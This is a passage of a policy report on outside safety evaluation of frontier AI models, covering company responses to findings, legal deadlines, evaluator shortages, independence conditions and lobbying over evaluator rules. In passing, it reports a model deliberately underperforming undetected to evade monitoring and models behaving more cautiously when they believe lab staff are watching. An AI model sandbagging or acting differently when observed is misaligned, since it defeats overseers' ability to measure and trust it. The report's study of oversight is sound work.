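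*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. They measure what companies promised, so a company that commissioned excellent tests without mentioning them in its policy could still score poorly.

### What companies did with outside findings

More testing would matter little if developers ignored the results. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* with the Belfer Center, a study of how companies and governments respond to findings from outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

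The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Casper and his co-authors classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described what could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) lacked a "specific and proportionate" company response on the public record.

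A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. For example, the study would probably record no response if the biosecurity firm found a way around Heron's safeguards and Larkfield blocked it the next day, but Heron's system card mentioned only "improvements following external feedback."

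The 86 percent therefore measures public accountability rather than how often companies leave dangers unfixed. Companies have good reason to keep some fixes private, because describing a fix can help an attacker find a similar flaw. If they had privately fixed half of the 154, the share left unfixed would be 43 percent, but nobody outside the companies knows the true figure.

Many of the 449 reports were also unsolicited, and a developer may respond differently to academics it has never met than to a firm it hired. The totals combine more than three years of reports, so they can't show whether developers became more responsive as legal deadlines approached. Developers also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

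Governments did not make up for the companies' silence. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings were used in policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action. The American state laws don't clearly fill this gap either, because none of them requires a developer to report its response to each finding. A company that hired testers only to comply with them would have little legal reason to document what it fixed.

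### How the changes line up with the legal dates

The earliest tests are hard to attribute to law. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early model versions since GPT-4, which it released four months before the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments had some influence later, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, which includes outside assessments, cites them as a reason for its publication.

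Google's decision to name its testers fits the legal dates better, because it came between spring and November 2025. In that period Google signed the EU Code, the EU duties began to apply and California enacted SB 53. The range of risks that outsiders tested also suggests that the EU rules had an influence. The next table lists the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess and shows which of them outsiders tested in four flagship models from the first half of 2026.

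| Named outside tests | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's "partly" refers to a test of biological design that it ran in partnership with the company Dyno Therapeutics.

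Only Google reported outside tests for all four risks. Before it signed the Code, it had described the scope of outside testing for Gemini 2.5 Pro as autonomous systems, cybersecurity, weapons and "societal risk." Part of the change may be relabeling, because the outside manipulation tests cover radicalization and harm to democracy, which would also fit under societal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code but reported no outside manipulation test for these models, and neither did Meta, which refused to sign.

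OpenAI and Google also gave testers less than the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests. The longest access either company reported in early 2026 was at most three weeks. Both may have lengthened their tests since EU enforcement began in August, but neither had visibly done so before then.

Mistral, a French developer, is another apparent counterexample to the view that European law drives testing. It signed the Code, but the index found no public mention of outside safety testing before the release of Mistral Large 3. The clause on outside evaluators applies only to models that carry systemic risk, so it may not have required outside testing for this model.

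Meta and xAI both released flagship models a few months after California's disclosure requirement took effect. In describing their outside testing, Meta named eight organizations, while xAI wrote two sentences and named none. The law may have prompted Meta to disclose more, but it applied to both companies and doesn't require names, so it can't explain why Meta went so much further.

### Other explanations

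More capable models are probably the most important alternative explanation. Meta concluded that Muse Spark, without safeguards, reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers. A company in that position has reason to consult biosecurity specialists whether or not the law requires it. The 2026 index also noted that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle, and that change could also have led to more testing.

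The same amount of testing also becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Testing a model that works for hours with software tools takes much more preparation. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when its testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Three weeks with such a model may reveal less than three weeks with GPT-5 did. A developer that kept its testing periods the same length may therefore have let the effective scrutiny of its models decline.

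The number of releases has grown as well. From April to September 2026, Anthropic released at least eight models or pairs of models, from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 5.5. If one outside group had tested each of them, this would have produced many reports without any increase in testing per model.

Evaluators have become easier to find, though there may still be too few. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023. A developer that could not find a suitable evaluator in early 2023 could have gone to AISI in 2025, whether or not a law required outside testing.

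Companies also give reasons other than the law for using outside testing. In August 2025, the month the EU duties began to apply, the industry's Frontier Model Forum (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a company's expertise. Companies might prefer to give those reasons even if a legal deadline also influenced them.

Some testing may be invisible because the US government keeps its review framework secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see it, and the government released 132 pages of records in September 2026. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) called the release only "very partly" revealing. An apparent fall in testing in summer 2026 could reflect a move from published evaluations to classified ones.

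### The incidents of summer 2026

The security incidents best explain the kind of access that developers promised in September. Their leaders proposed "embedded" evaluators with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development, but that embedded evaluators might have.

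No law in Europe or the American states required embedded evaluators. The European Commission announced its workshop on the subject only in late November, and a company preparing for Illinois's requirements would have looked for a compliance auditor instead. The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures.

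But developers had started to let outsiders examine more than finished models before that summer. METR lists a risk assessment exercise from February to March 2026, months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and another from August to October. The incidents seem to have accelerated a change already under way.

By December these promises had not produced enough public results to count as a rise in testing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promises but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outsiders amid doubts about the science and the evaluators'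 independence.

Control over publication is still unsettled. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators keep full editorial control. Four days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix reported problems before publication. The two positions could be compatible if the delay is short and the company can't change the text. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, which would not meet the forum's condition.

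### What a fair test of cause would need

System cards give release dates, but researchers need to know when the developer decided to hire outside testers. If Larkfield signed its biosecurity contract in January 2025, a bill from that March can't have caused that decision, even though the results appeared in October. Researchers would need contract dates, the number of days each team had, and a list of all flagship releases, including those that no outsider tested.

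Researchers would need a comparison that separates the EU Code's effect from the effects of stronger models and a growing supply of evaluators. They could compare outside biological testing with outside testing for manipulation, which the Code covers but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. Suppose the share of signatories' flagship models with outside manipulation tests rose from 20 percent before August 2025 to 70 percent afterward, while the share with outside biological tests rose from 60 to 80 percent. Manipulation testing would have risen by 50 percentage points and biological testing by 20, so the 30-point difference would be a rough estimate of the Code's effect.

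That estimate could still be wrong if models had suddenly become more persuasive or if a good manipulation evaluator had just become available. Meta would be a useful comparison because it faces the same technology and market for evaluators but never signed the Code. If Meta's manipulation testing rose by as much, the Code would be an unlikely cause. However, Meta is the only large American developer that refused the whole Code, so a single decision by its management could reverse the result.

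The AI Office is best placed to run this comparison because signatories must send it their assessments, including unpublished ones. It could release yearly totals for each of the four risks without naming companies or revealing what the testers found.

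## Whether there are enough qualified independent evaluators

From 2028, laws and public promises could call for about 75 outside assessments of frontier developers and their models each year. A few dozen specialists could handle that many short tests, but thorough ones would need well over a hundred people. Many people with the right expertise work for the developers or know them well.

### How many assessments a year

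The estimate below counts an outside test of one model for one risk as one assessment, and an audit of one company as another.

| Source of demand, per year from 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: providers × new flagship models each × four risks | 5 × 1 × 4 = 20 | 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 | 15 × 3 × 4 = 180 |
| Compliance audits under Illinois law, or a federal law that replaces it | 5 | 8 | 15 |
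| Separate audits under the White House pledge | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| IVO reports, if the FRONTIER Act passes | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 211 |

The range of 5 to 15 providers comes from the chairs of the EU drafting group. The high case assumes companies outside the Code, such as Meta, test as if they had signed it. The numbers of flagship models and audited companies are guesses. Six companies made the White House pledge, and the middle case assumes half of them will use one auditor for both the pledge and Illinois's requirements. About five companies would need an IVO, which would report twice a year, probably starting no earlier than 2029.

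About 85 percent of the middle total comes from a voluntary code with exemptions, so demand would be far lower if signatories used the exemptions freely. Demand could also be higher, because the table leaves out repeat tests. UK AISI suggests testing a model again after significant changes, such as new tools, or when outside research makes it more capable. One repeat per model would raise the middle EU figure from 64 to 128. The table also leaves out other countries, dozens of which want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

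The number of people needed depends on the depth of the tests. If four people spent two months on each test, one for the 20 business days that the Code suggests and one for preparation and writing, the 64 EU tests would keep about 43 people busy all year. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is much deeper. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will spend four months there studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. If every EU test took that much labor, the 64 tests would need 128 people.

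Evaluation work also comes in bursts. Anthropic and OpenAI both released major models on 22 September 2026, and one small team could hardly have spent 20 full days on each company's release in the month before.

### Who could do the work

Few organizations can both test a model and audit a company.

| Organization | Can it test models? | Can it audit compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| METR (nonprofit) | Yes, mainly for loss of control | Partly; it reviews developers' risk reports |
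| Apollo Research | Yes, mainly for deception | Outside its specialty |
| SecureBio | Yes, for biological risks | Outside its specialty |
| Irregular (security company) | Yes, for cyberattacks | Outside its specialty |
| CAISI and AISI (government) | Yes, especially for national security risks | Not their current role |
| AVERI (research institute) | Not its main work | Concentrates on how audits should work |
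| Accounting and security-audit firms | Only with specialists | Yes, if they hire frontier-safety experts |

METR's publications suggest that it has few staff for the amount of work it takes on. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report on how well public models can do AI research, had eleven contributors. Two of them, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, had also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report a month earlier with one colleague. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it only on the company's own report. METR has since begun embedding a team at Anthropic and plans two assessments at OpenAI.

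Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has also hired SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Consulting and accounting firms have far more staff than the nonprofits and know how to check records, but most of their staff have never tested a frontier model.

Such firms are starting to sell AI audits. The American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and the insurance startup AIUC have combined a standard audit of a company's data controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this promising. She also objects that the White House pledge sets no standards for auditors, but the audit firm she runs sells accredited AI assessments and would profit if governments required accreditation. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many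 evaluations lack critical components. He has a similar interest, because Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients.

### What limits the supply

The mathematician Maurice Chiodo argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work of any role that is missing. To examine Heron's biological safeguards, for example, a team might need a biologist, an engineer who knows how Larkfield trained the model to refuse, and a security specialist who can judge the monitoring. Larkfield would like to employ the same people and can probably pay them more than a nonprofit can.

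Evaluators also need good security, since a group that tests several developers' unreleased models is an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and that in May its systems were probed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A new evaluator would have to pay for similar protection before its first contract.

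Security clearances further limit the number of qualified evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, considers external evaluators particularly helpful in specialized or classified areas, where developers may lack data or expertise. But a private firm can't run a classified weapons test without cleared staff. American clearances usually take months and require citizenship, which excludes many British specialists.

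Computing costs rise as models take on longer tasks. If an evaluator sets Heron 200 tasks, runs each ten times and pays $100 a run, the bill is $200,000. Testers may also have to repeat tasks under different identities, because researchers at the nonprofit Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but repeating every run under a second identity would raise the bill to $400,000. Larkfield could let the evaluator use Heron for free, but the evaluator would then depend on the company it was testing.

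The remaining bottleneck is access, which developers control. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. Hiring more evaluators on the same terms would increase the number of shallow tests.

### Conditions for independence

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions that would make such evaluations credible:

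- Developers should not own or govern their evaluators, give them other significant business, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each developer should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security and customers' privacy.
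- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- They should have the access of highly privileged employees, including one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others work for METR or SecureBio, or lead AVERI, Transluce or FAR.AI, so their organizations could gain work and bargaining power. The letter offers AEF-1, a set of standard terms for evaluations, as an example of how to codify such conditions, and cites its early use by METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

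OpenAI's program, announced on 16 November, falls short of these conditions. It covers Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

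Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Apollo Research may also have a conflict of interest because it offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Significant sales of Watcher to OpenAI would breach the Forum's condition on other business.

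Anthropic's terms have improved. The company could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, though it redacted nothing. It now says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable, but he wants to be able to redact legally privileged information. The Forum's letter doesn't list privilege as a reason for redaction, and a company's lawyers could apply it broadly.

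Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and security site Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it won't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside.

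METR says it takes no money from frontier labs. Curi reported a conflict of interest in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Developers and safety officials add that the field is small and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. Both points are true, so strict independence rules would disqualify some of the most capable evaluators.

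Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The Belfer Center study compared evaluation organizations with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends borrowing those sectors' formal procedures for access, company responses, and checking that companies have fixed problems.

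Embedding evaluators within a developer may also weaken their independence. Chiodo says auditors primarily need access to people, but he fears that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will stop criticizing people who have become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Developers could rotate evaluators every few months, but that would require more evaluators.

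### How a shortage changes the law

The rules already allow for a shortage of evaluators. The EU Code has an exemption for signatories that search early and find no qualified evaluator, and California's deleted audit requirement and the FRONTIER Act's IVO duty were both written with delayed start dates.

Suppose there are 16 new flagship models a year, as in the middle estimate, and only two qualified biosecurity teams, which can each test one model every two months. Together they can test 12 models a year, leaving four untested. If Larkfield reserves its place in January, it gets its test and keeps its launch date. A rival that starts looking a month before release may have to delay its launch in Europe, because it can't show that it searched early. A third developer that searches early but finds both teams full can use the exemption and save the cost of the test, so the shortage also helps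 developers that would prefer not to find an evaluator.

Larkfield could even reserve both teams for the whole autumn, leaving its rivals to rely on exemptions or postpone their launches. That would raise rivals' costs, as in the strategy Salop and Scheffman described, without any change in the law.

The scarcity of auditors also makes anticipatory compliance harder to identify. If developers hurry to hire auditors in 2027, some may be preparing to comply with Illinois's law, while others may only fear that competitors will hire the best firms first. The second group would still be reacting to the law, but indirectly, and might start much earlier than the legal deadline alone would justify.

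### Whether mandates create their own supply

Supporters of mandatory assessment expect demand for evaluators to end the shortage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into it. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the bill's verification model, wants licensed organizations to compete and improve their methods. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, but it is promoting its own idea. Apollo Research argues more specifically that an outside group can spread the cost of rare expertise across several developers, but only if outside assessments become the norm.

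The argument is convincing for compliance audits. The middle estimate requires only eight audits a year under Illinois law, large firms already know how to examine records, and they have until 2028 to recruit a few safety specialists. Specialist testing will probably grow more slowly. A law can guarantee customers for people who test models for loss of control, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring that risk. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Without settled methods, a licensing office would have trouble judging which testers are competent.

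Having more auditors could also weaken audits, because developers choose and pay their auditors. Suppose a strict auditor charges Larkfield $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of reporting a deviation that would cost the company $10 million in penalties and lost sales. A lenient auditor charges $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of reporting one. Including the fee, Larkfield's expected cost is $5 million with the strict auditor and $1.5 million with the lenient one. Larkfield would choose the strict auditor only if that auditor's report were worth at least $3.5 million more to customers, investors or regulators. Otherwise strict firms lose clients, and each new competitor adds to the pressure on auditors to be lenient.

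In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a field experiment that Esther Duflo and three co-authors published in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI, where only one or two teams may be able to test a given risk, but central payment and spot checks would work even with few evaluators.

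The FRONTIER Act addresses leniency by letting the government revoke an IVO's license. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its license for years unless officials rechecked some of its work. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Illinois has less protection against lenient auditors because it doesn't license them. It bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but that doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

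## Whether early compliers got the rules they wanted

Companies lobbied to change the rules on outside evaluators while lawmakers were drafting them. A change counts as influence through early compliance only if a company asked for it first, the text then moved toward the request, and the company's own practice explains the move better than its size or lobbying does. Of the five cases here, the closest match is a change Anthropic won to a 2024 California bill, but that change concerned safety policies rather than outside evaluators, and the governor vetoed the bill.

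### The EU Code's changing clause

The experts who drafted the EU Code of Practice changed course twice on outside evaluators. Their first draft, from November 2024, would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment," for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* noted that this went beyond the AI Act. The drafters were unsure how far to go and asked readers when outside assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

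The second draft, a month later, required much less. A company needed outside assessors for a particular risk only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that developers had objected to a strict mandate, saying the field of evaluators was too young and fearing that outside assessment would be onerous and could turn into a system of pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and the draft presents the new clause as a response to both groups.

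Developers asked for a weaker clause and got one. But the drafters' note records only what developers feared, and doesn't attribute the change to anyone's experience with outside testers. A company that had struggled to hire testers would know they were scarce, but anyone else who had looked could have known this too.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) reversed the drafters' earlier position by making outside assessment the default before release, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe." The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the change for making it harder for companies to "self-exclude." WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, complained that the exemptions had weakened the requirement. The two groups may have been comparing it with different drafts, since the third was stricter than the second but had more exemptions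 than the first.

### What Microsoft wanted from the Code

Two unsigned papers, the two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and the five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, show what Microsoft asked for. Germany's public lobbying register identifies the sender. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) lists papers of those lengths that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. The deadline for written comments on the third draft was 30 March, so by April Microsoft was taking its case to one of the national governments that had a say in approving the Code.

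Microsoft argued in April that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing. It added that evaluation science was immature, that few outsiders could assess the risks, and that requiring outside assessment would use up limited safety resources without clear benefit. It wanted the Code to encourage outside assessment only when the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find qualified assessors.

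Microsoft's proposal was weaker than even the second draft, in which either additional risk or a lack of expertise could be enough to require a search for outside assessors. Suppose Heron is more capable than any model on the European market, and Larkfield employs five biosecurity experts. Under the second draft, Heron's new capabilities alone could have obliged Larkfield to look for outside assessors. Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code wouldn't even have encouraged Larkfield to look, because it has its own experts.

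Microsoft lost on the main point and on most of the details.

| Microsoft's request in April 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional | Required, with two exemptions |
| Stop emphasizing deep access to models, data and computing power for evaluators (Measure II.4.11) | Kept, with some access only "as appropriate" |
| Loosen the qualifications for evaluators (also Measure II.4.11) | Outsiders need significant expertise; a doctorate is one of several examples |
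| Take harmful manipulation off the list of mandatory risks | Kept as one of the four mandatory risks |

The February paper is more useful for the third part of the test because it appeals directly to existing practice. Microsoft objected that the second draft's terms for testing after release, which included engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access, went far beyond current norms. It wrote that developers gave selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. The final Code asks for adequate computing budgets and suggests longer tests than OpenAI or Google reported in early 2026, so existing practice does not appear to have set the standard.

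Companies did better on confidentiality. The second draft's list of qualifications required evaluators to be sufficiently independent of the developer, with contract terms to ensure impartial results. The final list drops that condition and adds that evaluators must agree to protect commercial secrets, though the clause still calls them "independent." But any company with secrets would want this protection, including one that had never hired an evaluator.

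The request closest to the final clause came from two researchers who worked for no developer. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a statement published by the think tank Interface, Soder and Oueslati (2025) asked for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final Code has a similar exemption, and its example of an adequate search also lasts four weeks. Others may have proposed the same period. The Code also kept the exemption for similarly safe models, which Soder and Oueslati did not want. Still, their proposal resembles the final clause much more than Microsoft's does.

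### Access to the drafters, and the threat not to sign

Developers had better access to the drafters than other participants. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, developers could attend special workshops with the chairs that were closed to about 350 other organizations. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral, since it campaigns against corporate lobbying, but the drafters confirm that they held workshops for developers.

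Companies did not have to comply early to be invited. The reported list of invited companies included Anthropic and OpenAI, which had worked with outside testers since 2023, but also Apple, Amazon and Meta. Google still complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

Companies sometimes won changes by lobbying alone, without having adopted a practice early. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should be an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The change also reduced the number of risks that outside evaluators might have to assess. An unnamed nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation too, but that this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright." The evaluator clause may have survived partly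 because companies were lobbying harder on other issues.

A voluntary code also gives reluctant companies bargaining power, because it achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign. Meta called the second draft of the EU code "regulatory overreach," and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that companies could use the threat of not signing to weaken the text. A company that already used outside testers and was likely to sign anyway could not make that threat as convincingly.

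The evaluator clause stayed in the Code despite the threat, and Meta refused to sign the final version. Google signed but still worried about the effect on innovation (Kroet, *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*, 2025). Microsoft also signed, although the Code contained the mandate it had opposed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents Microsoft, praised the final text for its flexibility and closer fit with the AI Act (Agence Europe, *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

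The evaluator clause went beyond companies' existing safety practices. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft as a whole drew largely on those practices, and that may be true of much of the Code.

### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have required a yearly third-party audit from 2026. In a July 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Anthropic said it would support the bill if he made certain changes. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of policing their precautions in advance. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Finally, it wanted the bill to drop a planned new agency.

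In August legislators removed the agency from the bill, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and made the quality of a company's safety protocol a factor in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The change on reasonable care meets the first two parts of the test, and there is some reason to think Anthropic's practice helped bring it about. The company had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, so it could point to a working example of the kind of document it wanted courts to consider. It would also have gained more from the change than a rival with no policy. But other companies and academics were pressing for amendments at the same time, and Wiener needed votes, so he might have accepted the same proposal from a company that had never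 written a safety policy.

The August changes left the audit in place. OpenAI opposed the whole bill, arguing that such rules should be federal, and Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, so the veto is weak evidence of what he thought of audits.

Legislators deleted SB 53's audit requirement, already delayed until 2030, to satisfy the bill's opponents. On this clause, the companies and trade groups that resisted the bill gained more than a supporter could have by showing that audits worked. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said developers should have to give more detail about their tests. The law passed without that addition.

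OpenAI tried more directly to turn early compliance into a legal advantage. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it proposed that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. If California had agreed, OpenAI's preparations for the EU and the federal government would also have met the state's requirements, making *s* close to 1 in the earlier rule for when to prepare.

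OpenAI made a clear request of California, based on its own record, but legislators granted very little of it and gave the company no credit for signing the EU Code.

### New York follows California

New York's RAISE Act also started with a requirement for a yearly third-party audit, which was dropped at some point between the first 2025 bill and the March 2026 amendments. In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the clearest public complaint from a leading lab, which was not about the audit. He said that the bill was too broad and that a company could be fined millions of dollars for minor technical breaches.

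The final law covers fewer companies than the bill the legislature passed that month, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large. These changes partly addressed Clark's complaint, but Anthropic's own practice is unlikely to be the reason. Trade groups and technology investors also disliked the bill, and Governor Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's. The California law she chose as the model, SB 53, has no audit requirement, so following it would have left New York without one even if no lab had asked.

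Early compliers could gain influence indirectly. If a company's practice shapes the first state's law, the company benefits again each time another state copies that law. Copying can also help a rule's opponents. The opponents who got the audit requirement removed from California's SB 53 also made it less likely that New York would restore one.

### Illinois keeps its audit

Illinois best supports the idea that cooperative companies get a say in the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, including its yearly compliance audit, while trade groups opposed it. Legislators kept the audit and amended the rules on who could serve as an auditor, in ways that addressed concerns raised by Anthropic and others.

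Anthropic had good reason to care about auditors' qualifications. An auditor who understands records but not AI safety could charge a large fee, misread a biological test and publish a damaging finding. A rule requiring long experience auditing frontier developers would have been worse, because nobody had that experience. The final text avoids both problems by letting an accounting firm qualify if it hires safety specialists.

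The text changed to address Anthropic's concern, but other groups had similar concerns. Anthropic had promised audits but had not yet had an independent one, so it could not offer its own as a model. At most, legislators listened to a company that had promised to comply early.

Lawmakers may simply have been listening to a supporter of the bill, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. A developer that had never invited in an outside tester could have endorsed SB 315 and asked for the same amendment. Separating the two explanations would require a developer that supported the bill without having used outside testers, or one that used them and opposed it.

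Critics can also point out that the audit duty favors OpenAI and Anthropic over some smaller rivals, but this advantage is a weak explanation for the two companies' support. The duty exempts the smallest developers, but those just above the $500 million revenue line would spend a larger share of their revenue on audits than OpenAI or Anthropic would. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 0.004 percent from one earning $50 billion. Neither share is large enough to drive a competitor out. The two companies seem at least as likely to have wanted predictable rules, or a good reputation after two years of arguing about SB 1047.

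### Two labs and one federal audit

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audits in September 2026. The bill's July text already contained the compliance audit and the licensed assessors (IVOs), so the endorsement can't be why they were included, though it may help the bill pass. OpenAI had wanted federal rules since 2024, so its support for a legal mandate was less of a change than it might seem.

Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, evaluators under Anthropic's draft would need no license and would certify their own qualifications. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

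The clause on evaluators would suit a company in Anthropic's position because self-certification would let existing arrangements continue. If Congress instead adopted the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, any evaluator Anthropic had already chosen might fail to qualify as an IVO, and the company would then have to find another.

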